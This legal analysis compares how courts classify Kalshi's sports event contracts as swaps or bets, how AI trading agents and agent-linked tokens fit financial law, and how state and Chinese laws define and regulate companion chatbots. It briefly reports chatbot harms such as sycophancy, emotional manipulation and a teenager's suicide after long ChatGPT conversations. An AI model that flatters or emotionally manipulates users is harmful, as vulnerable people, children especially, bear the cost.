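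The boundary between derivatives and gambling was in dispute long before prediction markets. In *Irwin v. Williar* (1884), the Supreme Court treated a contract for future delivery as a wager if the parties intended only to settle the difference in price, not to deliver the goods. Congress later chose to supervise futures exchanges, starting with grain in the 1920s, and traders now settle many futures in cash without being considered gamblers.

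### A $10 contract on a football result

A customer who expects the home team to win on Sunday can bet $10 at a sportsbook. At odds of 3 to 2, the customer receives $25 if the team wins and nothing if it loses. The customer could instead spend the $10 on a prediction market, buying 25 contracts at 40 cents each. Each contract pays $1 if the team wins so, leaving fees aside, the customer again receives $25 or nothing.

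The main difference is who takes the other side of the bet. The sportsbook sets the odds and keeps Sam's $10 if the team loses. The exchange matches Sam with another trader, who pays $15 for contracts that pay out if the team does not win, and the two payments fund the $25 prize. The exchange earns its fee whoever wins. Vladeck (2026) notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that Kalshi sometimes takes part in the transactions on its own platform, so this difference is not always clear. Sam can also sell the contracts early. If the home team scores first and the price rises to 70 cents, they sell for $17.50. Many sportsbooks also offer to buy back a bet, at a price they choose.

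Sam's purchase meets the definition of a bet, with $10 as the stake, the game as the uncertainty and $25 as the prize. It also meets the literal definition of a swap, because the payment depends on an event, a home win, that has commercial consequences for the team's owners, its sponsors and the bars near the stadium.

Sam's contract is probably not a security. Sam hopes for a profit, but nobody is running a business with Sam's money, and whatever Sam wins the other trader loses. The players' efforts decide the game, but they are not managing an investment for Sam. Some event contracts come closer to securities law. A contract on whether a named airline will go bankrupt could be a "security-based swap", which the SEC regulates, because the event would directly affect the finances of a company that has issued securities. The SEC and CFTC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of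 'Swap' and 'Security-Based Swap'* (June 2026) asks the public where that line should fall.

If Sam's contract is a bet, the company needs a licence from each state where it takes bets, and pays that state's gambling tax. New York takes 51 per cent of online sportsbooks' revenue, while Nevada takes at most 6.75 per cent. Most states that allow sports betting set the minimum age at 21, but Kalshi accepts customers at 18. States can also forbid particular bets, or all gambling, as Utah does. New Jersey told Kalshi in 2025 that its contracts broke the state's ban on betting on college sports, an offence that carries fines of up to $100,000.

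If the contract is a swap, the CFTC regulates Kalshi. Members of the public may trade swaps only on an exchange the CFTC has approved as a designated contract market. The approval process is long, but a designated exchange can then add a contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, and can open trading on the next business day. Under a rule the CFTC adopted in November, exchanges must report event contracts from 29 January 2027 as they do futures, and must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

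The federal label causes a problem because swaps are restricted to approved exchanges. If every sports bet is a swap, Sam's sportsbook has been selling swaps illegally since Dodd-Frank took effect, even with a state licence.

### Why Kalshi says the states have no say

The CFTC designated Kalshi as a contract market in 2020, after a nine-month review. A competitor began offering sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi followed a month later. Sports contracts made up more than 90 per cent of its trades in 2025 and 95 per cent of its revenue. In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey ordered it to stop, and Kalshi sued both.

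Kalshi argued before the Ninth Circuit that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law in three ways. Express preemption occurs when Congress writes the displacement into a statute, field preemption when federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave states no room, and conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a designated exchange, so most of the dispute is about whether a sports contract is a swap.

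### The Third Circuit: sports contracts are swaps

On 6 April 2026 a panel of the Third Circuit voted two to one to keep in place an order that stopped New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Judge Porter's majority opinion reasons as follows:

1. Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on designated exchanges, and Kalshi runs such an exchange.
2. A contract is a swap if the payment depends on an event "associated with" a potential economic consequence. New Jersey wanted the event to be "joined or connected" with a financial measure, but the statute does not demand that much.
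3. The result of a game qualifies because sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and communities gain or lose by it.
4. Kalshi's sports contracts are therefore swaps, and the CFTC regulates them.
5. The field that federal law occupies is trading on designated exchanges. Gambling is a wider field, and Kalshi does not claim that federal law displaces all state gambling rules.
6. State enforcement would also obstruct Congress's purpose, because Congress created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state regulation.

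Judge Roth dissented, although she conceded that on a plain reading Kalshi's contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition of a swap. She relied on a strong presumption that Congress does not displace state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, and thought the Act left room for state law. She and New Jersey also warned that the majority's reading would put bingo games and ping-pong matches under the CFTC. The majority called such cases far-fetched and noted that Congress had authorized the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" "swap", so the agencies could exclude them.

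Kalshi also benefited from the Third Circuit's low threshold for a preliminary order. A company needs only a "reasonable" chance of winning, which can be less than even. None of the appeals courts has yet given a final judgment on the merits.

### The Ninth Circuit: sports contracts are bets

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada on 28 August 2026, by three votes to none. The trial judge, Andrew Gordon, had first sided with Kalshi in April 2025, then changed his mind after hearing a similar case that the trading platform Crypto.com brought. Judge Nelson's opinion for the appeals court accepts Kalshi's first premise and rejects most of the others:

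1. Federal law does expressly displace state regulation of swaps on a designated exchange.
2. Courts decide what a swap is. Nelson cited *Loper Bright*, and noted that even the CFTC, which supported Kalshi, accepted that the judges could decide this.
3. In ordinary speech, a game is an event and the winner is its outcome. Nobody calls the Dodgers' winning the World Series an "event", and dictionaries mark that use of the word as archaic or rare.
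4. Congress has legislated on gambling repeatedly and specifically, and would not have overturned that work through broad words in a Wall Street reform bill.
5. Kalshi's contracts are bets. A customer who backs the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points makes the same gamble at Caesars Sportsbook and on Kalshi.
6. Kalshi listed the contracts unlawfully in any case, because a CFTC regulation prohibited contracts on gaming.

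The fourth step relies partly on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the cigarette case. In both cases the literal words favoured federal authority, but the judges did not believe that Congress had made so large a change so quietly. Kalshi had also advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", which counted against it, as Whoop's advertising did before the FDA.

The distinction between an event and its outcome is the weakest part of the reasoning. A central bank's decision to raise interest rates is also the outcome of a scheduled meeting, and few people doubt that a contract on it is a derivative. The trial court's other test, whether the event is inherently connected with an economic consequence without counting effects further downstream, works better. A hurricane destroys property by itself, while a football result matters financially only because of what sponsors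 and fans do afterwards. A judge must still decide which effects are too far downstream to count.

The argument about limits is more persuasive. Judge Gordon objected that Kalshi's reading "knows no limiting principle because anything could be defined as an event". That reading would put nearly all sports betting under a derivatives regulator, though states have historically regulated gambling. The Third Circuit answered that agencies can write exceptions, but this solves the problem only if the agencies write them.

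Kalshi has a good reply based on another part of Dodd-Frank, the Special Rule on event contracts. The rule, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, unlawful activity or something similar. If contracts on games could never come under the CFTC, it is hard to see why Congress gave the agency a power to ban them. The Ninth Circuit answered that the CFTC had banned them. Judge Lee agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Special Rule gave him pause, because it seems to leave the agency a choice. He saw no need to resolve the point while the ban was in force.

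The argument is awkward for Kalshi because of what it argued in 2024. In a case over its contracts on control of Congress, it persuaded a federal court in Washington that elections are not "gaming", partly by saying that the word referred to contracts on games such as the Super Bowl.

### The other circuits

Two more appeals courts have ruled, both for the states. In the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), Judge Gibbons held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts are swaps. She also held that even if they are, federal law does not displace the gambling laws of Ohio or Tennessee. That alternative holding goes further than the Ninth Circuit did, and Kalshi would have to overturn both holdings to win. It has asked the court to rehear the case, according to VitalLaw's *Kalshi challenges ruling that sports contracts aren't swaps* (2026).

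In November the Fourth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to grant Kalshi an injunction against Maryland's gaming law (Halvorsen, *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*, 2026). The two judges in the majority agreed for different reasons (Tupikova, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*, 2026), so the ruling gives other courts less guidance than the vote suggests.

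| Appeals court | Date | State laws at issue | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | April 2026 | New Jersey | 2–1 | For Kalshi: the contracts are swaps, and federal law displaces state law |
| Ninth | August 2026 | Nevada | 3–0 | For the state: the contracts are probably not swaps |
| Sixth | September 2026 | Ohio, Tennessee | 3–0 | For the states: not shown to be swaps, and no preemption even if they are |
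| Fourth | November 2026 | Maryland | 2–1 | For the state: the court upheld the refusal of an injunction |

Trial courts have split too. A federal judge in New York refused Kalshi an injunction in July 2026. A federal judge in Arizona granted it one in May, but that order is unlikely to survive because Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit.

### Where the dispute stood on 6 December 2026

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to hear its case, as NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) reports. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request. So did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, the tribe whose 1987 Supreme Court victory limited state control of gambling on tribal land, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). The justices have not ruled, so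 Kalshi's sports contracts have federal protection in New Jersey but not in Nevada.

In late October, the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies, as Vladeck recounts. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts generally refuse to halt an ongoing state prosecution. Several appeals courts do not apply that rule when the federal government brings the suit, so the CFTC may be able to obtain an order that Kalshi could not.

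The CFTC has been rewriting its rules to support the federal label. In 2024, under its previous leadership, the agency proposed to ban all event contracts on gaming and the other listed activities. Chairman Michael Selig withdrew that proposal in February 2026. In October the agency issued a final rule that excludes wagers at licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. It also proposed a rule that would include sports event contracts in the definition, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026).

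These two documents answer the objection that Kalshi's reading has no limit, but do so by making the label depend on where the customer trades. Sam's $10 would be a bet at the sportsbook and a swap on the exchange, even though the stake and prize are the same. A court that looks at substance over form may find that hard to accept.

The October proposal could still matter a great deal in court. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and Dodd-Frank authorizes the CFTC and the SEC to define "swap" jointly. The states would reply that an agency can refine a definition but cannot add things the word does not cover. If the Supreme Court agrees with the Ninth Circuit that a bet on a game is not a swap, the proposal will probably fail.

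### The public-interest rule of 4 December

On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule that amends Regulation 40.11, its old prohibition, and adds an appendix on how it will judge event contracts. The rule has the same title as the June proposal, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, describes two steps. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves one of the activities that Congress listed. If it does, the contract is not automatically banned, and the agency considers whether it is contrary to the public interest.

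The rule also narrows the meaning of "involve". The old regulation covered any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" gaming. Under the new rule, a contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. A contract on how many people watch the Super Bowl would presumably not involve gaming, since nothing in the game determines its payout. Sam's contract depends on the game itself, so the CFTC would still have to consider the public interest.

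It would probably pass. In its June proposal, the agency favoured contracts on final scores, point differentials, season statistics and progress through a tournament, if they settle on objective data that the league has verified. It disfavoured contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, single actions within a game, fights and sport below college level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*. A single player or official can usually control such things, which makes them easier to rig.

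The final rule mainly weakens the sixth step in the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Once the rule takes effect, 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, Nevada can no longer argue that federal regulations prohibit all gaming contracts. Courts will then need to answer Judge Lee's question about the Special Rule. The rule does not change the court's main holding, because a finding that a contract serves the public interest does not make it a swap.

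A day earlier the agency had proposed 226 pages of rules to protect retail customers. Gayed reports that they would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and funding accounts by credit card. These are familiar concerns in gambling regulation. If the CFTC adopts the rules, customers will get more similar protection under either label, and the main remaining differences will be tax, the minimum age and whether a state can prohibit the contracts.

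### AI agents that trade event contracts

An event contract has the same legal status whether a person or an AI agent buys it. The CFTC has addressed AI trading only in general terms. In January 2024 it warned customers not to believe promises that AI trading bots would bring them large profits. That December its staff reminded exchanges and other registered firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI, including AI from an outside supplier. Neither document classifies the maker of an agent that trades event contracts, so the following example is hypothetical.

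Suppose Sam pays $20 a month for an agent that reads injury reports and buys contracts on Sunday's games without asking first. If the contracts are swaps, the agent's maker is probably a commodity trading advisor, the CFTC's counterpart to an investment adviser for people paid to advise others on trading futures or swaps. CFTC rules exempt advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients, much as *Lowe* protects newsletters. An agent that places Sam's orders directs Sam's account, so its maker could not use that exemption.

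If the contracts are bets, the federal category no longer applies, and the maker is closer to a tipster or a person who places bets for others. State gambling law would apply instead, and some states restrict taking money to place someone else's bets. The maker's legal position therefore depends on the dispute between Kalshi and the states, even though the maker is not a party to it.

### Tokens sold around AI agents

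Some developers of AI agents also sell crypto tokens that buyers associate with the agent's success. *Howey* decides whether such a token is a security. Take a hypothetical developer who sells a token for $10, pools the proceeds and gives them to an agent that trades event contracts. The developer promises to spend most of the agent's profits on buying back tokens, which should raise their price. A court would examine four elements:

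1. Buyers invest money. Courts have accepted payment in cryptocurrency as enough.
2. The enterprise is common, because the developer pools the funds and all holders gain or lose together.
3. Buyers expect a profit, since the developer promises buybacks.
4. The profit comes from the efforts of others, because buyers do nothing except hold the token.

The developer's best defence concerns the fourth element. In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that investments in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people were not securities, because the promoter had done its important work before the sale and the profit then depended on how long the insured person lived. A developer who releases a finished agent and does no further work on it could likewise argue that the profit depends on the markets and on the agent, which is not a person. But few developers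 stop work at release. Buyers still rely on the efforts of a developer who updates the model, pays for its computing power and chooses its data, and a court would probably treat the agent as that developer's tool.

Small changes to the facts can change the label. If the token only pays for use of the agent, and people buy it for that purpose, it resembles the housing cooperative shares that the Supreme Court held not to be securities in *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975). If the developer promises nothing and the token is a joke that people trade for fun, the SEC staff's February 2025 statement on meme coins suggests that it would not be a security either. Calling the scheme a game would not be enough to avoid securities law. In *SEC v. SG Ltd.* (2001), a federal appeals court in Boston let the SEC's case proceed against a self-described game website that sold shares in imaginary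 companies, because the site had promised players steady profits.

### What carries over to other AI services

Judges in the prediction market cases accepted that a service can fit the words of a category and still fall outside it. They asked what else the category would cover if it included that service. Makers of health chatbots can use the same argument against a broad reading of "device". A company's own marketing is likely to count against it in any of these disputes, as it did for Kalshi and Whoop. A regulator's support does not guarantee a win. Kalshi has lost in three of the four appeals courts that have ruled, even though the CFTC supported it in court and rewrote its rules in the company's favour.

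Most AI companies cannot use Kalshi's main argument. Kalshi holds a federal licence under a statute that gives one agency exclusive jurisdiction, and it argues that states therefore cannot regulate it. Coinbase Advisors has a weaker version of this protection, since federal law stops states from requiring SEC-registered advisers to register with them but still lets them prosecute fraud. The maker of a general chatbot or a companion app has no federal licence. When it denies that its product is a medical device or an investment adviser, it is usually asking for no regulator, whereas Kalshi is asking for a different one. If it succeeds, it has no federal category to invoke against a state that writes a new law for its product.

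## Companion chatbot: a category written for the new service

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed such laws for companion chatbots, conversational AI systems designed for, or capable of, a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare all twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

Older legal categories mostly don't cover companion chatbots. Their makers usually avoid medical claims or keep to the cautious wording that the FDA accepts for wellness products. The apps offer friendship, so laws against unlicensed therapy may not apply, and they give no financial advice. Online safety laws such as Britain's mainly concern content that users see from one another, but a companion app's user often talks only to the company's own model. A regulator who wants to act has to use a law written for another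 purpose, as Italy's data protection authority did against the companion app Replika.

Legislators were mainly worried about children. James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, claimed in a New York State Senate press release that three in four teenagers use AI companions. The group's 2025 survey supports a weaker claim, that 72 per cent had tried one and about half used one at least a few times a month. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for the vote on the state's bill, says the bill aims to address "emotional manipulation risks", especially in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide.

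### Three definitions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs" (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition adds "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. "Including" normally introduces examples, so a system that meets social needs in some other way could perhaps also qualify.

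New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", whether romantic or platonic. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system qualifies only if it remembers earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal matters.

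New York's second law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has a much shorter test. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not mention friendship or feelings. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska likewise cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

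California's definition depends on what the system can do, even if its maker advertises something else and most customers never use that capability. New York's 2025 definition depends on purpose, because it covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. It resembles the intended-use test for medical devices, if that test is read broadly to count design as evidence of intended use.

A purpose test is easier to escape than a capability test. A company could remove the unprompted questions about feelings from a romantic companion, leave everything else as it was, and fall outside New York's 2025 law, because the definition requires all three features. Under a capability test, the product would still be covered after that change, even if the company added a disclaimer like the one OpenAI attached to ChatGPT Health. But a large language model can converse about almost anything, so a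 capability test also covers many products that people don't think of as companions.

### What the exclusions leave out

The exclusions are meant to solve that problem. When a California State Assembly committee analysed SB 243 in 2025, the bill excluded only customer service bots. The final version excludes three groups:

- bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
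- video game characters that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, if they do not sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

New York's 2025 law excludes customer service systems, internal business tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. It has no exclusion for games or speakers. Because the last of its exclusions depends partly on marketing, a company's advertising can help keep its system outside the law, as it can with a wellness product.

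S9051B uses the core of the 2025 definition but not its exclusions, and its own exemptions are narrower. A customer service, research or productivity tool is exempt only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A company therefore has to limit what the product can do to qualify, because describing a general product differently is not enough. A business's internal use of any system is also exempt.

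### Five products tested against the definitions

A romantic companion app that remembers the user's birthday, asks how the day went and says it missed them meets all three definitions, unless its maker has dropped one of the features listed in New York's 2025 law.

A general assistant is harder to classify. Suppose a widower uses one at work for spreadsheets and talks to it every night about his late wife. The assistant is capable of meeting his social needs, so it probably meets California's definition, and the exclusion for productivity bots does not help the maker because he does not use it "only" for that. The maker could argue that a sympathetic reply is not a relationship, but that argument gets weaker as the assistant remembers more from night to night. The maker has a better case under New York's 2025 law because it can say that it designed and marketed the assistant for work, unless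 its advertising also promises a warm personality that gets to know the user. S9051B covers the assistant with little room for dispute.

California's law excludes a video game character that can talk only about the game. If a player can tell a blacksmith character about their divorce and get a thoughtful answer, the exclusion no longer applies, and a court would have to decide whether the character can meet the player's social needs. New York's 2025 law probably doesn't cover the blacksmith, because few game studios design characters to discuss the player's own life. S9051B covers it if a generative model writes its lines, whatever it talks about. None of the three laws covers a character with a fixed script.

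Consider a tutoring bot with the persona of an owl called Professor Hoot. If the owl can discuss only mathematics, it can hardly meet anyone's social needs, so it is probably outside SB 243. If it talks with a child throughout a school year, remembers the child's worries about a test and offers comfort, it is much closer to being covered. The exemptions in S9051B do not mention teaching, although a company might argue that tutoring is a form of "technical assistance". If that argument fails, the persona itself becomes a problem, because the law restricts any suggestion that the chatbot is an authority figure or has a professional relationship with a child.

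A talking teddy bear that runs on a language model would be a companion chatbot in California. The state's exclusion for smart speakers does not fit it, because its maker sells it as something to love and its outputs are likely to produce an emotional response. New York's 2025 law would not cover a bear that forgets each conversation, however attached the child becomes. S9051B covers the bear because it applies to systems that communicate by sound as well as writing, and the maker could not let the bear tell a child that it is alive.

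### What the twelve laws require

All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol that detects suicidal or self-harming statements and refers the user to crisis services. Ten of the twelve impose further duties when the user is a minor. Several also prohibit a chatbot from posing as a mental health professional.

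State disclosure rules differ a good deal. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and again every three hours (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Washington goes further and requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to any user to be human.

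Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require crisis protocols to include an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what happens when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number. California and Hawaii require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

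The protections for minors typically include blocking sexual content, discouraging emotional dependence and providing parental controls. Most apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is under 18, but Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate age. Connecticut, unusually, bars companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The capability test there determines both whether the law covers a product and whether companies may offer it to minors. Colorado's ban on false professional claims extends to dietitians and lawyers.

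The right to sue matters as much as any of these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) that California's right to sue could lead to significant damages claims. But plaintiffs must have suffered an actual injury, so a missing notice alone would not normally be enough. Washington and Oregon also let users sue. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the penalty under the state's 2025 law as up to $15,000 a day.

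| Statute | Main duties start | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation and other remedies |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Public prosecutors, and a harmed child or the child's parent |

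### Unpredictable rewards and Adam's Law

The version of SB 243 that Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, and nothing in the statute replaces it.

The idea of restricting unpredictable rewards comes from gambling. A slot machine pays out on an unpredictable schedule, which keeps people playing longer than regular payments would, and gambling regulators restrict game design partly for that reason. In 2021, for instance, Britain banned online slots from celebrating losses as wins. A companion app might reward users with a new storyline or an unexpectedly affectionate message instead of money. These rewards are harder to regulate because they are harder to identify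 than a slot machine's payouts, since a warm reply could be a reward or just conversation.

Some of the idea survives in newer laws. Tobey and colleagues list points and rewards among the engagement tactics that states want companies to keep away from minors. The CHATBOT Act, a bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents turn rewards off.

California followed SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which keeps SB 243's definition and greatly expands the duties towards children. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory off. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must assess the risks to children before it releases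 a new chatbot, and must undergo independent audits. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A one-hour limit is much easier to check than a rule on rewards, though it also cuts off harmless conversations.

The same law also uses an older category, the medical device. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless they designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Probably no chatbot qualifies for the exception yet, because none appears to have FDA authorization. A company that tells the FDA its chatbot isn't a device could hardly claim the exception in California.

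SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as the reminder every three hours to take a break. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027.

### New York's S9051B

S9051B restricts twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A company may not let its chatbot do any of the following with a minor:

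1. suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. present its outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
5. raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
6. use health or personal information that the user disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
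7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful drug or alcohol use;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help;
11. put user engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

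The fifth and sixth items are close to the features that defined an AI companion in New York's 2025 law. In one year the state went from using these features to identify a companion to prohibiting them for children. Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

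The law covers general assistants because its definition includes any generative system that holds a conversation, and an assistant that answers questions on every subject cannot use the exemptions for narrow tools. A company may offer the restricted features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has used an approved method to determine this. Not knowing a user's age is therefore no defence, and a company that does not check ages must remove the features for everyone in New York, including the widower.

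Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, a consultant's commentary, highlights the phrase "at any point". The law applies to features that produce the listed behaviour at any point in an interaction and does not expressly require a pattern, so one unexpected compliment to a child could be a violation. In California, where the standard is "reasonable measures", a company could defend itself by showing how it tested the chatbot. Adam's Law restricts only flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

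In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa reports, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. Under the memory rule, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The same reading would stop it from considering that the child talked about suicide the night before, although Oregon requires companies to act on repeated signs of this kind. California avoided this problem by exempting information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its limit on memory. New York's attorney general can write rules to carry out the law, but it is unclear whether a rule could add an exception that the legislature left out.

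### Objections and replies

Businesses most often object that the definitions are too broad. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned in 2025 that SB 243 might apply to ordinary website bots and virtual assistants. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of the New York bill, argued that it would in effect ban minors from useful educational and research tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the final law could force companies to restrict homework help and coding assistants.

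Adam Raine's case is the best argument for a broad definition. He confided in ChatGPT, a general assistant, so a definition limited to products sold as companions would not have covered his death, which led to California's second law. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI will test what the company owed him. A broad definition also does little harm when the duties are light. Under SB 243, the maker of a general assistant mostly has to tell people that it is an AI and publish a plan for users in crisis, which a responsible company would do anyway. The objection to broad definitions is much stronger against S9051B, which combines an even broader one with limits on opinions, memory and praise. A tutor would be worse if it could not say "I'm proud of you", and the risk of a $25,000 penalty for one remark could lead companies to keep minors out altogether.

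Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is uncertain "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Steyer called the New York law the strongest in the country for children's AI safety. Both may be right, since broad wording leaves companies fewer loopholes but makes it harder for them to know what is allowed.

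Companies also complain about a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Supporters can point out that the enacted laws have a common core and that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. A company could meet most of the disclosure and crisis duties with one careful design. The rules for minors are harder to combine, because California's law rewards a company for testing and documentation, while New York's depends on what the chatbot wrote to a particular child.

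Age checks raise a privacy problem for adults as well as children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation but opposes age checks for all users. Ambrose prefers letting parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps would then have to respect. New York's law addresses part of the privacy problem. Companies must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that needs no government ID or preserves anonymity, and must delete the information afterwards. They may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor.

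California's method is closer to the one Ambrose proposes. Operators start with an age signal from the phone's or computer's operating system. A company that prefers not to determine age can give every user the child protections instead. The signal is less intrusive than an ID check, but it is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device.

The free speech objection is serious for New York because several items on its list depend on what the chatbot says. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to recognize a new kind of speech that states may keep from children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld age checks for pornography sites. *Paxton* supports New York's restriction on sexual material but gives much less support to its restrictions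 on flattery and opinions.

Defenders could reply that the state is regulating the design of a commercial product, and that a chatbot's claim to be alive is false. States have wide power over deceptive commercial statements, so the items on deception have a better chance in court than the one on opinions. If judges strike down some items, the rest can survive, because the legislature made the provisions severable. All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts are still deciding in the lawsuits over deaths.

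### China's rules on human-like AI

China has one national rule rather than state laws. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Article 2, as translated in the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies the measures to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in China a service of continuing emotional interaction that imitates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication.

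This is a functional test. A Chinese official would look at the interaction the service provides, while a California court would look at what the system can provide. The romantic app and the talking bear clearly meet the Chinese definition. Customer service does not, according to Latham & Watkins, and a tutor that keeps to its subject probably doesn't either. The widower's assistant is again doubtful, because the company offers a general tool and the emotional interaction develops through one person's use of it.

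Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definition too loose and propose a general description followed by a list of examples. They would also separate the duties of companies that offer the service directly from those of their suppliers, and would consider users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people. The last proposal would help the widower, because most of the American laws, apart from their crisis provisions, treat him like any other adult.

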